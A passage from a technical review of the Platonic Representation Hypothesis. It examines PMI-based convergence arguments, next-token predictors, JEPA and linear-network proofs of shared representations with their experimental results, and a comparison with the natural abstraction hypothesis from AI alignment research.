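"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares all three layouts with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. Each layout was first rotated, shifted, rescaled and if necessary mirrored to fit CIELAB as closely as possible. The paper concludes that co-occurrence in images and in text recovers roughly the same perceptual arrangement. But it shows the match only as four pictures side by side, with no score and no comparison with shuffled colours.

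The visual side also contains no neural network, only a table of pixel co-occurrence counts, so it can't show whether vision models learn this arrangement. Nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, where colour changes gradually, so their co-occurrences should place similar colours together. The language result is more surprising, because RoBERTa and SimCSE learned from text alone.

The study builds on *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which did measure the match, using RSA with a rank correlation to compare language models with CIELAB on 18 colour words. The language model BERT matched CIELAB loosely, scoring 0.24 when the words appeared in controlled sentences. At that score, the model and CIELAB agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more similar, compared with 50% by chance. The smallest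 version of BERT scored only 0.08, and larger models generally scored higher, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

Abdou and colleagues also represented each colour word by its PMI with every word in the vocabulary. This scored 0.11 to 0.17, less than BERT, so simple co-occurrence counts evidently don't account for everything BERT learned about colour. The result is not a direct test of the proposed endpoint, which concerns the PMI between pairs of colour words.

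### What real data and models lack

Real observations lose information and contain noise. Captions omit much of what pictures show, and the same scene can produce many photographs and many sentences. Noise is the lesser problem for this argument. If a writer chooses at random between two synonyms for light rain, each synonym has half the probability of the event, but the factor of one half cancels in the PMI ratio, so both synonyms have the same PMI values as the event itself. Descriptions that merge different events are the larger problem, such as a single word for both light and heavy rain.

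The argument also requires images and text to sample events in the same way, but people don't write about everything they see. Some of these omissions are harmless too. If writers in the weather example leave out half of all sunshine at random, the PMI of sunshine with itself rises from 0.90 to 1.69, and the PMI of light and heavy rain falls from 0.13 to −0.12. No single constant can undo both changes, so the inner products no longer match. But the distances stay exactly the same because the omissions cancel in the distance formula.

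They no longer cancel if what people leave out depends on the combination. People may write about bananas and about yellow things but rarely mention that a banana is yellow, because everyone knows it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that the colours that language models associated with objects correlated more strongly with text than with human perception, and that the models did worst on objects with one typical colour. This kind of reporting bias changes distances, and more text of the same kind won't remove it.

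Models also differ in what counts as occurring together. In the proof, two observations form a positive pair if they are close in time. Many contrastive vision models instead use two altered copies of one picture, while word2vec uses words that appear near each other in a text. Models that define pairs differently could learn different PMI tables even if they observed the same events. Bangachev and colleagues point out that PMI may also differ between datasets and modalities.

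Contrastive models divide their scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Huh and colleagues show that a fixed temperature only rescales the PMI kernel, but CLIP and SigLIP learn the temperature during training. According to Bangachev and colleagues, the inner products in the best solution then no longer equal PMI plus a constant.

PMI may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (2023) distinguishes relatedness, which PMI captures, from similarity. Two words are similar if one could replace the other in most contexts. For example, "coffee" is related to "cup" but similar to "tea". The dimensions that vision models have in common mostly distinguish kinds of objects, which seems closer to similarity than to relatedness.

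Finally, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* finds that the convergence trend flattens under stricter tests of distance, which is hard to reconcile with convergence on exact PMI values.

### Next-token predictors

The language models in the 2024 comparison learned by predicting the next token, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Among the vision models, only those based on CLIP had contrastive training. The paper's main cross-modal experiment therefore contains no pair of models that both meet the theory's assumptions.

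PMI does appear in next-token prediction, but in a different place. A language model computes a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and has a vector $g(y)$ for every possible next token. It assigns token $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) uses the fact that PMI equals $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$ to estimate PMI with a generative model. For a perfect next-token predictor, it follows that

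$$f(x)\cdot g(y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(y)+\log Z(x)$$

This is an inner product between a context and a token. The Platonic hypothesis is about inner products between two contexts, which the training objective never uses.

Two models can therefore make identical predictions and still have different kernels, like the two networks in the previous section, one of which stored an entry twice. For example, doubling the first entry of every context vector and halving the first entry of every token vector leaves all the products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ unchanged but can change which contexts are nearest neighbours.

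Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that if two models make the same predictions and their vectors span all the available dimensions, an invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's. If the vectors don't span all the dimensions, this holds only for the parts that affect the predictions. Huh and colleagues cite an earlier version of this theorem, by Roeder and colleagues, among the evidence that predictive models also learn co-occurrence relations. But an invertible linear map can stretch some directions more than others, which changes distances and neighbours, so the theorem doesn't show that the two models share a kernel.

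Any further agreement must come from how training selects among equally good solutions. Karkada and colleagues analysed this for word embeddings that, like language models, have two sets of vectors. From a particular kind of random starting point, training keeps the two sets balanced, which removes the freedom to stretch. The resulting kernel is the co-occurrence table with its negative eigenvalues made positive. In this case, co-occurrence therefore determines the geometry, but inner products don't equal PMI.

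#### Months in a circle

Karkada and colleagues also found signs of co-occurrence geometry in Gemma 2 2B, a next-token predictor. They observed that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. Each row of the months' co-occurrence table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The main directions of variation in such a table are sine and cosine waves, and the strongest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle.

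As the theory predicts, the months formed a circle in Gemma's internal representations, historical years lay along a curve, and the representations of US states varied smoothly across the map. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the co-occurrence of musical chords.

Karkada and colleagues then reset all co-occurrences between months to the level expected by chance. Word embeddings trained on the altered table still arranged the months in a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. This supports the Platonic hypothesis, since two datasets can disagree about many individual word pairs and still lead to the same geometry.

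However, the evidence from Gemma is mostly a resemblance between shapes. The theory generally doesn't predict the size of the patterns correctly, and Karkada and colleagues left out the strongest direction among the US states because it reflected the number of tokens in a state's name. They also tested only text models, so the results don't show that a vision model would learn the same geometry.

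#### A shared hierarchy instead of PMI

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains similarity between next-token predictors without PMI. It uses pairs of invented languages in which each sentence is generated as a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for four levels, producing 16 words. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and vocabulary for the lower ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper symbols but different words.

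The best possible predictor works up the tree from the words so far, inferring the hidden symbols, and then down to the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, the middle layers encode probabilities for the shared symbols. Doshi and colleagues trained separate transformers on the two languages and found that their similarity peaked in the middle layers, close to the theoretical prediction. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels and when the models had more training data. According to the theory, more data increases similarity because it lets a model learn more rules.

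On this account, models converge on beliefs about hidden causes but never become identical, because their middle layers also keep language-specific details that they need to predict the next word. Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions could likewise be two surface forms of one hierarchy, but they tested only languages. They also built the shared hierarchy into their data, so their experiments show what would follow if the world had such a structure. Whether photographs and sentences share one is still an open question.

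## Proofs that separately trained models can reach the same representation

The PMI argument covers one kind of contrastive learner and one kernel. Later proofs give conditions under which two separately trained models must learn the same representation, whatever that representation is. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proved in October 2026 that models of different modalities can agree up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. They also trained a small text model whose representations agree with DINOv2's more closely than those of much larger language models do.

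### How a JEPA learns

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns by predicting the representation of one view from that of another. The views might be two crops of a photograph or two captions of one scene. Unlike a masked autoencoder, which has to fill in missing pixels, a JEPA only has to match vectors, so it can ignore details that differ between the views.

Many JEPAs use an extra network for the prediction step. Balestriero and LeCun leave it out and train the encoder $f$ to give both views in a positive pair the same vector. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every input the same vector, so training needs a condition that rules this out. One such condition is whitening, which requires the vector's $k$ entries to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated:

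$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E f=0,\;\;\mathbb E ff^{\top}=I_k$$

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the world has finitely many states, and each modality turns every state $z$ into its own distinct observation $g_m(z)$. Suppose also that positive pairs link the same states, with the same probabilities, in every modality. If all the best solutions to the training problem are rotations of each other, then every modality's best encoder satisfies

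$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h^*(z)$$

where $h^*$ is one representation of the world and $Q_m$ is a rotation. The models' kernels are then identical, which is the strongest kind of agreement in the ordering by Shi and colleagues.

The proof uses the fact that each observation identifies its state. We can therefore replace every photograph or sentence with its state without changing the loss. The vision model and the text model then have the same loss function, and so the same best solutions. These solutions differ only by rotations, so the models do too.

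The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the solution is unique up to rotation. For the whitened objective, positive pairs can be treated as links between states. Let $1=\mu_0\ge\mu_1\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the normalised table of link strengths. The best encoder uses the eigenvectors for $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, and it is unique up to rotation if there is a spectral gap, meaning $\mu_k>\mu_{k+1}$.

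In the weather example from the previous section, the states are light rain, heavy rain and sunshine. If positive pairs follow the co-occurrence probabilities given there, $\mu_1$ is 0.78 and $\mu_2$ is 0.18. With one entry per vector, the best encoder puts both kinds of rain at 0.73 and sunshine at −1.36, for a loss of 0.44. Using the entry to separate light from heavy rain would give a loss of 1.63, because the two often occur together. A vision model and a text model would therefore both separate rain from sunshine, and their values could differ only in sign.

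This argument doesn't require vectors that reproduce a PMI table, so it even applies to the clock that alternates between tick and tock. A JEPA with one-entry vectors would represent the two events as 1 and −1.

#### Pairs that show the same state

Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as "two observations of one scene". Taken literally, this description undermines the theorem, because if both views in every pair show the same state, any encoder whose output depends only on the state has zero loss. In the weather example, one model could separate rain from sunshine while another separates light rain from heavy rain. Both would be optimal, but their outputs would be uncorrelated.

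Li (2026) proved in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the best solutions are not all rotations of one another whenever the number of states exceeds the number of entries in each representation by more than one. With 60 states and 8 entries, the best solutions form a set with 436 dimensions, and rotations account for only 28 of them.

The formal theorem still holds because it also allows pairs that connect different but related states. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) acknowledge in *Platonic Reasoning* that exact same-state pairs leave no spectral gap. The theorem therefore applies only if the modalities are consistent about which scenes are related, as well as which observations show the same scene. Captions may link related scenes, since one caption often fits several photographs, but such a caption does not identify a single state.

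### Good views and bad views

Balestriero and LeCun allow for several observations of one scene by adding a nuisance to each, meaning details that only its modality contains, such as the viewpoint of a photograph or the wording of a caption. Good views have independent nuisances, as when two people describe the same scene. Bad views are altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two masked versions of a sentence, and they share a nuisance, so an encoder can match them by recording the lighting or the wording.

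An encoder that records nuisance has less room for what the modalities share. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of a whitened encoder's representation that the scene explains, from 0 to 1. Then the error that remains after the best rotation satisfies

$$\min_Q\,\mathbb E\,\lVert Qf_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2)\rVert^2\;\ge\;2k\,\big(1-\min(\rho_1,\rho_2)\big)$$

Two unrelated encoders have an error of $2k$. The bound doesn't require a spectral gap, so Li's objection doesn't apply to it. However, it gives only a minimum error. Two encoders can discard all nuisance information and still differ, as the weather example shows.

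Balestriero and LeCun measured $\rho$ in text models trained on captions, using each model's 32 strongest directions. It was 0.80 with good views, 0.66 with bad views and 0.61 with next-token prediction. The errors against DINOv2 were 33.5, 39.4 and 40.3 respectively, which is the order the theory predicts. But unrelated encoders would have an error of 64, so even the good-view model was far from matching DINOv2 up to a rotation.

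#### Next-token prediction as training on bad views

The loss of a next-token predictor has the same two parts as that of a JEPA. For a context $c$ followed by the token $y$, it is

$$-\langle h(c),w_y\rangle+\log\sum_v e^{\langle h(c),w_v\rangle}$$

The first term brings the context's vector closer to the vector of the token that follows, so the positive pair is a passage and its continuation. Both come from the same document and share its author's wording and style. The second term prevents collapse by penalising high scores for all tokens.

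Contexts that precede the same token also end up near each other. These links are weak, since a common word such as "the" can follow passages about different scenes. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models need so much text before they place descriptions of the same scene near each other. They present this as a prediction to test, because their theorem about bad views assumes a single encoder and doesn't cover next-token prediction.

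Such views are bad for alignment but may be useful for other purposes. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) used an artificial task in which the next token depended on both the scene and a detail that good views discard. A whitened JEPA matched the scene better than a next-token predictor did, but a linear classifier using its output had a loss of 0.67 nats per token, compared with 0.39 for the next-token predictor. When the detail had no effect on the next token, the JEPA did slightly better.

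Xu also notes that the uniqueness proof covers whitening, but the experiments used LeJEPA, which pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose there are two scenes with two observations each. An encoder that records only the scene produces two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. An encoder that also records the nuisance produces up to four, which can fit better. In Xu's example, every optimal encoder separates two observations of the same scene, and some optimal encoders are not rotations of each other. This proves that good views don't guarantee agreement under such an objective, though Xu chose the example to make the effect occur.

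### Tests on captions and web text

Balestriero and LeCun first trained a text network with 33 million parameters on Flickr30k, where each photograph has five human captions. One version paired different captions of the same photograph (good views), and another paired masked parts of one caption (bad views). On 1,000 test pairs, neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.23 for good views, 0.13 for bad views and 0.12 for next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its score only to 0.13, so access to matched captions doesn't by itself explain the gain.

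They then used text from 940 million web images, each with its original description and two captions generated by an image-captioning model. These three texts served as good views of one another. The table gives neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 test.

| Text model | Parameters | Training | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 109 million | 21.6 million samples | 0.109 |
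| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.111 |
| Bad-view JEPA | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.088 |
| Good-view JEPA | 109 million | 900 million samples | 0.184 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | At least 15 trillion tokens | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | At least 15 trillion tokens | 0.154 |

The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from the first two rows. That number is rough. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the saving in tokens is only 14-fold. Balestriero and LeCun also did not score earlier versions of the next-token model, which may have reached 0.11 sooner. Li adds that the two runs differ in how often they repeat data. A comparison at equal numbers of samples is cleaner. With 33 million parameters and 21.6 million samples, good views scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

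The score of 0.184 is an average of three runs. A fourth, with a stronger regulariser, scored 0.121, but the average of all four is 0.168, still higher than the language models' scores. The good-view model also led on unbiased CKA, with 0.51 compared with 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, so its advantage isn't limited to nearest neighbours. Even so, 0.184 means that fewer than two neighbours in ten match.

The generated captions are a more serious concern. The text model never saw an image, but most of its training text came from a captioning model that did. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the generated captions with a paraphrase from a text-only model, the overlap in a smaller experiment fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The comparison with Qwen and Llama therefore doesn't separate the effect of good views from the effect of unusually visual training text. The comparison between the three training methods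 is fairer because all three used the same texts, though only the good-view method had its settings tuned.

Video made it possible to test good views for images too. With good views in both modalities, meaning different frames and different captions of a clip, the overlap was 0.067. It was 0.059 with good views only for text, 0.043 with good views only for images, and 0.039 with neither. DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed more with the image model trained on crops than with the one trained on frames. So agreement depends on two models learning from matching kinds of pairs, as the theorem implies.

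#### Captioning through one rotation

If an image encoder and a text encoder agree up to a rotation, a decoder for one should work with the other's vectors once they are rotated. Balestriero and LeCun trained a decoder to reconstruct captions from the text model's vectors. To caption a photograph, they rotated its DINOv2 vector into the text model's space and gave the result to the decoder. They fitted only the rotation to image-caption pairs.

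After the rotation, an image and its caption had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Balestriero and LeCun therefore trained the decoder on vectors with added noise, about three times as long as the vectors, so that it could tolerate this mismatch. The best version scored 0.838 on COCO by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match human-written ones. Captioners built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, score up to 0.918.

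A linear map without the rotation constraint did slightly better than the rotation on Flickr (0.531 compared with 0.504), where the fitting data came from, but worse on COCO (0.635 compared with 0.802). The more flexible map evidently picked up patterns specific to Flickr, which is good evidence that the shared part is approximately a rotation.

Balestriero and LeCun could also find the rotation without any pairs, using the method of Schnaus and colleagues. On average, 1.8% of the candidates were closer to a query than its true match was, the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. The bad-view JEPA did nearly as well, at 2.6%, while next-token prediction on the same text failed in half its runs. So the advantage on this test comes mostly from using a JEPA, and less from good views.

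### Scale or training pairs?

Huh and colleagues see scale as a cause of convergence, but model size is not a variable in the JEPA theorem because the theorem describes the best possible encoder with unlimited data. A larger network could still come closer to that encoder, consistent with the capacity hypothesis.

In the experiments, more data helped most when the training pairs were good. As the number of distinct images behind the text rose from 0.41 million to 50.9 million, overlap rose from 0.090 to 0.115 with good pairs but stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 with bad ones. A larger network did not always help. With text from 50 million images, the 109-million-parameter model scored 0.116, lower than the 33-million-parameter model's 0.125.

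These results don't contradict the capability trend among language models, but they suggest that changing the training objective increases alignment more directly than scaling does. They also weaken the case for a link between alignment and general ability. A 109-million-parameter text encoder can't do most of what Qwen2.5-72B can, yet its representations align more closely with DINOv2's.

Balestriero and LeCun later addressed the problem of the generated captions by training on Wikipedia text. To create the second view, they prompted a language model to describe afresh the scene behind each passage. Their 109-million-parameter model aligned with DINOv2 better than language models of up to 284 billion parameters did. However, they chose the prompts by how well the trained models aligned with the image encoder on a few hundred pairs, so this selection directly favoured a high score.

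*Platonic Reasoning* also gives a formula for the highest alignment possible, which the 2024 information cap lacked. If a frozen image encoder and a text encoder have whitened vectors with $k$ entries each, the error after the best rotation is at least $2k(1-\rho)$, however large the text encoder is. Here $\rho$ is the average, over the image encoder's directions, of the highest correlation that any function of the text can achieve with each one.

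### When gradient descent selects one solution

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that separately trained deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, can reach the same representation. If two such networks learn the same targets with SGD, every layer of one matches every layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and each receives its own invertible transformation of the same inputs.

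This is surprising because most solutions don't match. As in next-token prediction, one part of the network can stretch a direction and the next can undo it. But SGD takes finite steps on random batches, which has roughly the same effect as minimising

$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Stretching a direction reduces the gradient in one layer and increases it in the next. The total is smallest at one particular balance, which doesn't depend on how the inputs were transformed.

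Suppose a network must reproduce two unrelated quantities of equal variance, both with the same amount of noise. Its hidden layer multiplies them by $a$ and $b$, and its output layer divides by $a$ and $b$ again. The gradient penalty is then

$$c_1\Big(\frac1{a^2}+\frac1{b^2}\Big)+c_2\,(a^2+b^2)$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, and it is smallest when $a=b$. If a second network receives the second quantity multiplied by 100, only $c_1$ changes, so its hidden layer also represents both quantities on the same scale. Weight decay gives a different result, because it penalises the weights themselves. It would leave the first network with $a=b$, but the second with $b=10a$.

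Ziyin and Chuang list six conditions that break the agreement: weight decay, infinitely small training steps, different transformations of the targets, stopping at a suboptimal solution, features available to only one network, and learning rates too high for training to settle at the balanced solution. Weight decay is common, and vision and language models usually have different targets, so the proof doesn't cover the main case in the Platonic hypothesis. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, reports positive but imperfect alignment in nonlinear networks.

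Ziyin and Chuang attribute the agreement to the gradient penalty, which isn't one of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. The agreement doesn't depend on extra capacity or many tasks, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is a simpler fit to the data. But the penalty still favors some of these solutions over others, which makes it similar to a simplicity bias.

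### Same order, different distances

Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. They proved that if training takes infinitely small steps, the initial imbalance between the two matrices persists throughout. Two runs from different random starting points therefore end with different distances between encoded inputs, however much data they have, but weight decay removes this difference.

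This result only appears to contradict Ziyin and Chuang's finding that weight decay breaks agreement, because the inputs differ. Both autoencoder runs receive data in the same form, so weight decay leads them to the same balance. In the example above, the two networks receive differently scaled inputs, so weight decay leads them to different balances.

In experiments with plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of autoencoders met the criteria for shared distances or neighbours at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from 4,096 training examples. The theory's predictions were less accurate for nonlinear image classifiers. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images shared their neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted unreliable agreement.

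Their other theorem compares two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a small idealised world. Given enough data, a squared distance $D$ under InfoNCE becomes

$$2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

under the spectral loss, where $t$ is the temperature. This function always increases, so both models rank all distances in the same order and have the same neighbours. But it compresses large distances. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73, so a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2.2. CKA therefore stays below 1, which would produce the pattern behind the Aristotelian hypothesis.

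Simulations confirmed the theorem, although agreement on the full order took about 17 billion examples. All 64 pairs of real image networks trained with the two objectives failed even the test for shared neighbours, and an increasing curve explained only 15% of what a straight line left unexplained. Shi and colleagues also found almost no uneven stretching between pretrained vision and language models, so such stretching probably isn't what separates them.

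### Which premises real models meet

| Premise | Proofs that need it | Existing vision and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Each input identifies the same underlying state | JEPA theorem, linear networks | No, because captions omit details |
| Both models learn from the same pairs or targets | JEPA theorem, linear networks | Usually not; DINOv2 learns from crops and language models from continuations |
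| Both models have the same objective | JEPA theorem, linear networks | Rarely across modalities |
| The best solution is unique up to rotation | JEPA theorem | Not for next-token prediction, which allows any invertible linear map |
| Training reaches a best solution | All | Unknown, and at most approximately |
| The network is linear | Linear networks, autoencoder | No |

Balestriero and LeCun state that none of their own experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so models can still agree when one of them fails. For the whitened objective, the error is also provably bounded when the positive pairs differ between modalities. The bound is proportional to the difference between the two tables of links divided by the spectral gap, so it is useful only if the difference is small compared with the gap. Balestriero and LeCun checked the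 bound on 300 randomly generated worlds, where the actual error never exceeded 18% of it, but they did not measure the difference or the gap for natural images and text.

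## Comparison with the natural abstraction hypothesis

The Platonic hypothesis concerns the whole table of similarities that a model produces. A related idea from AI safety research concerns individual concepts, such as trees, temperature or the speed of a wheel. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at the same ones. Wentworth divides it into three claims:

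- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many kinds of cognitive system learn approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until only a few quantities remain predictable, such as their number and total energy. Little other information helps a mind predict distant or later events, so Wentworth expects different minds to settle on the same quantities.

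His telephone theorem makes part of this precise. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) gave a full proof in *Natural Abstractions*. In a chain of variables that each depend only on the one before, later variables can lose information about the first but can't gain it. The amount of information can't fall below zero, so it levels off, and whatever is left must pass from each variable to the next almost unchanged.

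### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observed parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\approx 0,\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\approx 0\qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

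Mediation means the two parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$. Redundancy means either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$.

Wentworth and Lorell use a die of unknown bias as an example. To put numbers on it, suppose a box contains equal numbers of fair dice and loaded dice, and a loaded die rolls a six half the time. Someone draws one die, rolls it 1,000 times and splits the results into two batches of 500. A fair die gives about 83 sixes per batch and a loaded one about 250, with a typical variation of around ten. We can therefore identify the type of die almost with certainty from either batch alone, a condition called redundancy. If we don't know the type, seeing 250 sixes in the first batch leads us to expect about 250 in the second. But if we already know that the die is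 loaded, the first batch gives us no further information about the second, a condition called mediation. Because both conditions hold, the type of die is a natural latent over the two batches.

The type is not a natural latent over two single rolls, because one roll reduces the uncertainty about it only from 1 bit to 0.91 bits on average. No other latent meets both conditions exactly. Any pair of results can occur, so the two rolls have nothing in common that we could determine with certainty from each roll alone, yet they are not independent. Natural latents therefore don't always exist, and whether they do depends on how we divide the observations.

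### When one mind's concepts are present in another's

Two minds can make the same predictions with very different internal models. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to know whether her concept of the die's bias is somewhere in Bob's model.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that natural latents are exactly the ones for which she can be sure. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. The argument is short:

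1. Bob's latent mediates, so all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must be in it.
2. If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from either part, so it belongs to that shared information. Bob's latent therefore determines hers.
3. Conversely, Bob could simply use all of $X_1$ as his latent, since $X_2$ is independent of $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. To be sure that her latent is a function of his, Alice needs one that she can recover from $X_1$ alone. The same goes for $X_2$, so her latent must meet the redundancy condition.

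In the dice example, Bob might track the exact number of sixes in the first batch instead of the type of die. His latent contains more detail than Alice's, but it still reveals the type. If both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that same result.

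### Point by point

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) calls the Platonic hypothesis the "academic relative" of natural abstractions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of AI safety research, lists the 2024 paper among the outputs of this line of work. But the two hypotheses make different claims.

| | Platonic hypothesis | Natural abstraction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
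| What converges | The similarity of every pair of inputs | Particular concepts |
| Why | Many tasks, large networks and a preference for simple solutions | Little information about a system survives at a distance, and every predictor needs what does |
| For which minds | Neural networks trained on broad data | Most capable cognitive systems, including people |
| Role of scale | Similarity rises with it | Systems need enough general capability |
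| What has a proof | Idealised learners reach the same kernel | Natural latents translate between models |
| What researchers have measured | Similarity scores for hundreds of models | Very little directly |
| What would count against it | Similarity stops rising although both models improve and their data carry the same information | Capable, general systems in one environment use different concepts |

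The theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures guarantees identical kernels, but only for two models with the same objective and matching training pairs. The natural latents theorem assumes nothing about training, but it establishes only that one model's latent determines another's, not that any learner will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that learners will use them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system with limited room for information would benefit from using it.

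The two hypotheses also differ on the role of scale. In a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Wentworth says that systems with very different senses need more capability before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once we could build instruments to detect them. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that a larger system may track the world in more detail than people can follow. If so, more scale might even move AI systems away from human concepts.

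Wentworth and Lorell cite the 2024 paper as evidence that networks converge on common internal representations. The paper is weak support for their natural abstraction hypothesis, because a neighbour overlap of 0.16 doesn't identify any concept that two models share. Mahner and colleagues found recognisable dimensions in many vision models, and Bangachev and colleagues extracted sparse features. Both findings are closer to the kind of evidence that would support the hypothesis. But both studies used models trained on photographs or text produced by people, so they don't test whether very different minds would converge.

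### Shared concepts without shared geometry, and the reverse

Suppose two models represent each of four photographs with two numbers, one for the animal and one for the setting. Model A gives the animal ten times the weight of the setting, and model B does the opposite.

| Photograph | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Dog outdoors | Cat indoors |
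| Dog outdoors | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | Dog indoors | Cat outdoors |
| Cat indoors | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | Cat outdoors | Dog indoors |
| Cat outdoors | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | Cat indoors | Dog outdoors |

Both models have the same two concepts, and we can read each concept directly from either model. Yet the models share no nearest neighbours, and their CKA is only 0.02. The natural abstraction hypothesis could hold for such models while the Platonic hypothesis failed.

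A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a more extreme case. Dots come from a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters, and the plane is then smoothly distorted until no clusters are visible. A suitable model could still estimate which cluster each dot came from. Any reversible distortion preserves information, but it can change the distances between dots and which dots are neighbours.

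Two models can also have identical kernels without sharing the same natural abstractions. Suppose one model represents a gear by its speed and temperature, on suitable scales. A second model rotates this representation by 45 degrees, so its two numbers are proportional to the sum and the difference of speed and temperature. The kernels are identical, and every similarity measure used to test the Platonic hypothesis gives a perfect score. But Chan, Lang and Jenner use such mixtures as examples of what should not be a natural abstraction. On their reading, the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a roughly discrete set of concepts, because otherwise each mind could use a slightly different blend.

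We could still calculate the gear's speed from the second model, so both models contain the same information. They differ in which quantities they keep separate, which we can't determine from a kernel. We would have to examine which quantities the rest of each network uses.

### Gaps in the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that abstractions are worth studying, but they argue that the theorems of 2023 did not support the main claims. None showed that learners converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions are discrete, or that they are much smaller than the systems they summarise. Wentworth had once called the claim about size "basically proven". The evidence on whether networks learn the same features was mixed. For example, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the same architecture and data order learned different representations of a mathematical task.

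They also point out that information theory does not account for how a system encodes information. Scrambling a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse preserves all of its information, but makes the message useless to a reader. Two minds could therefore have equivalent latents in Wentworth's sense without any feasible way to translate between them. This is a serious gap, since the practical appeal of the hypothesis is that people could recognise an AI system's concepts. Kernels are better suited to translation, because researchers can calculate the rotation that connects two representations with matching kernels.

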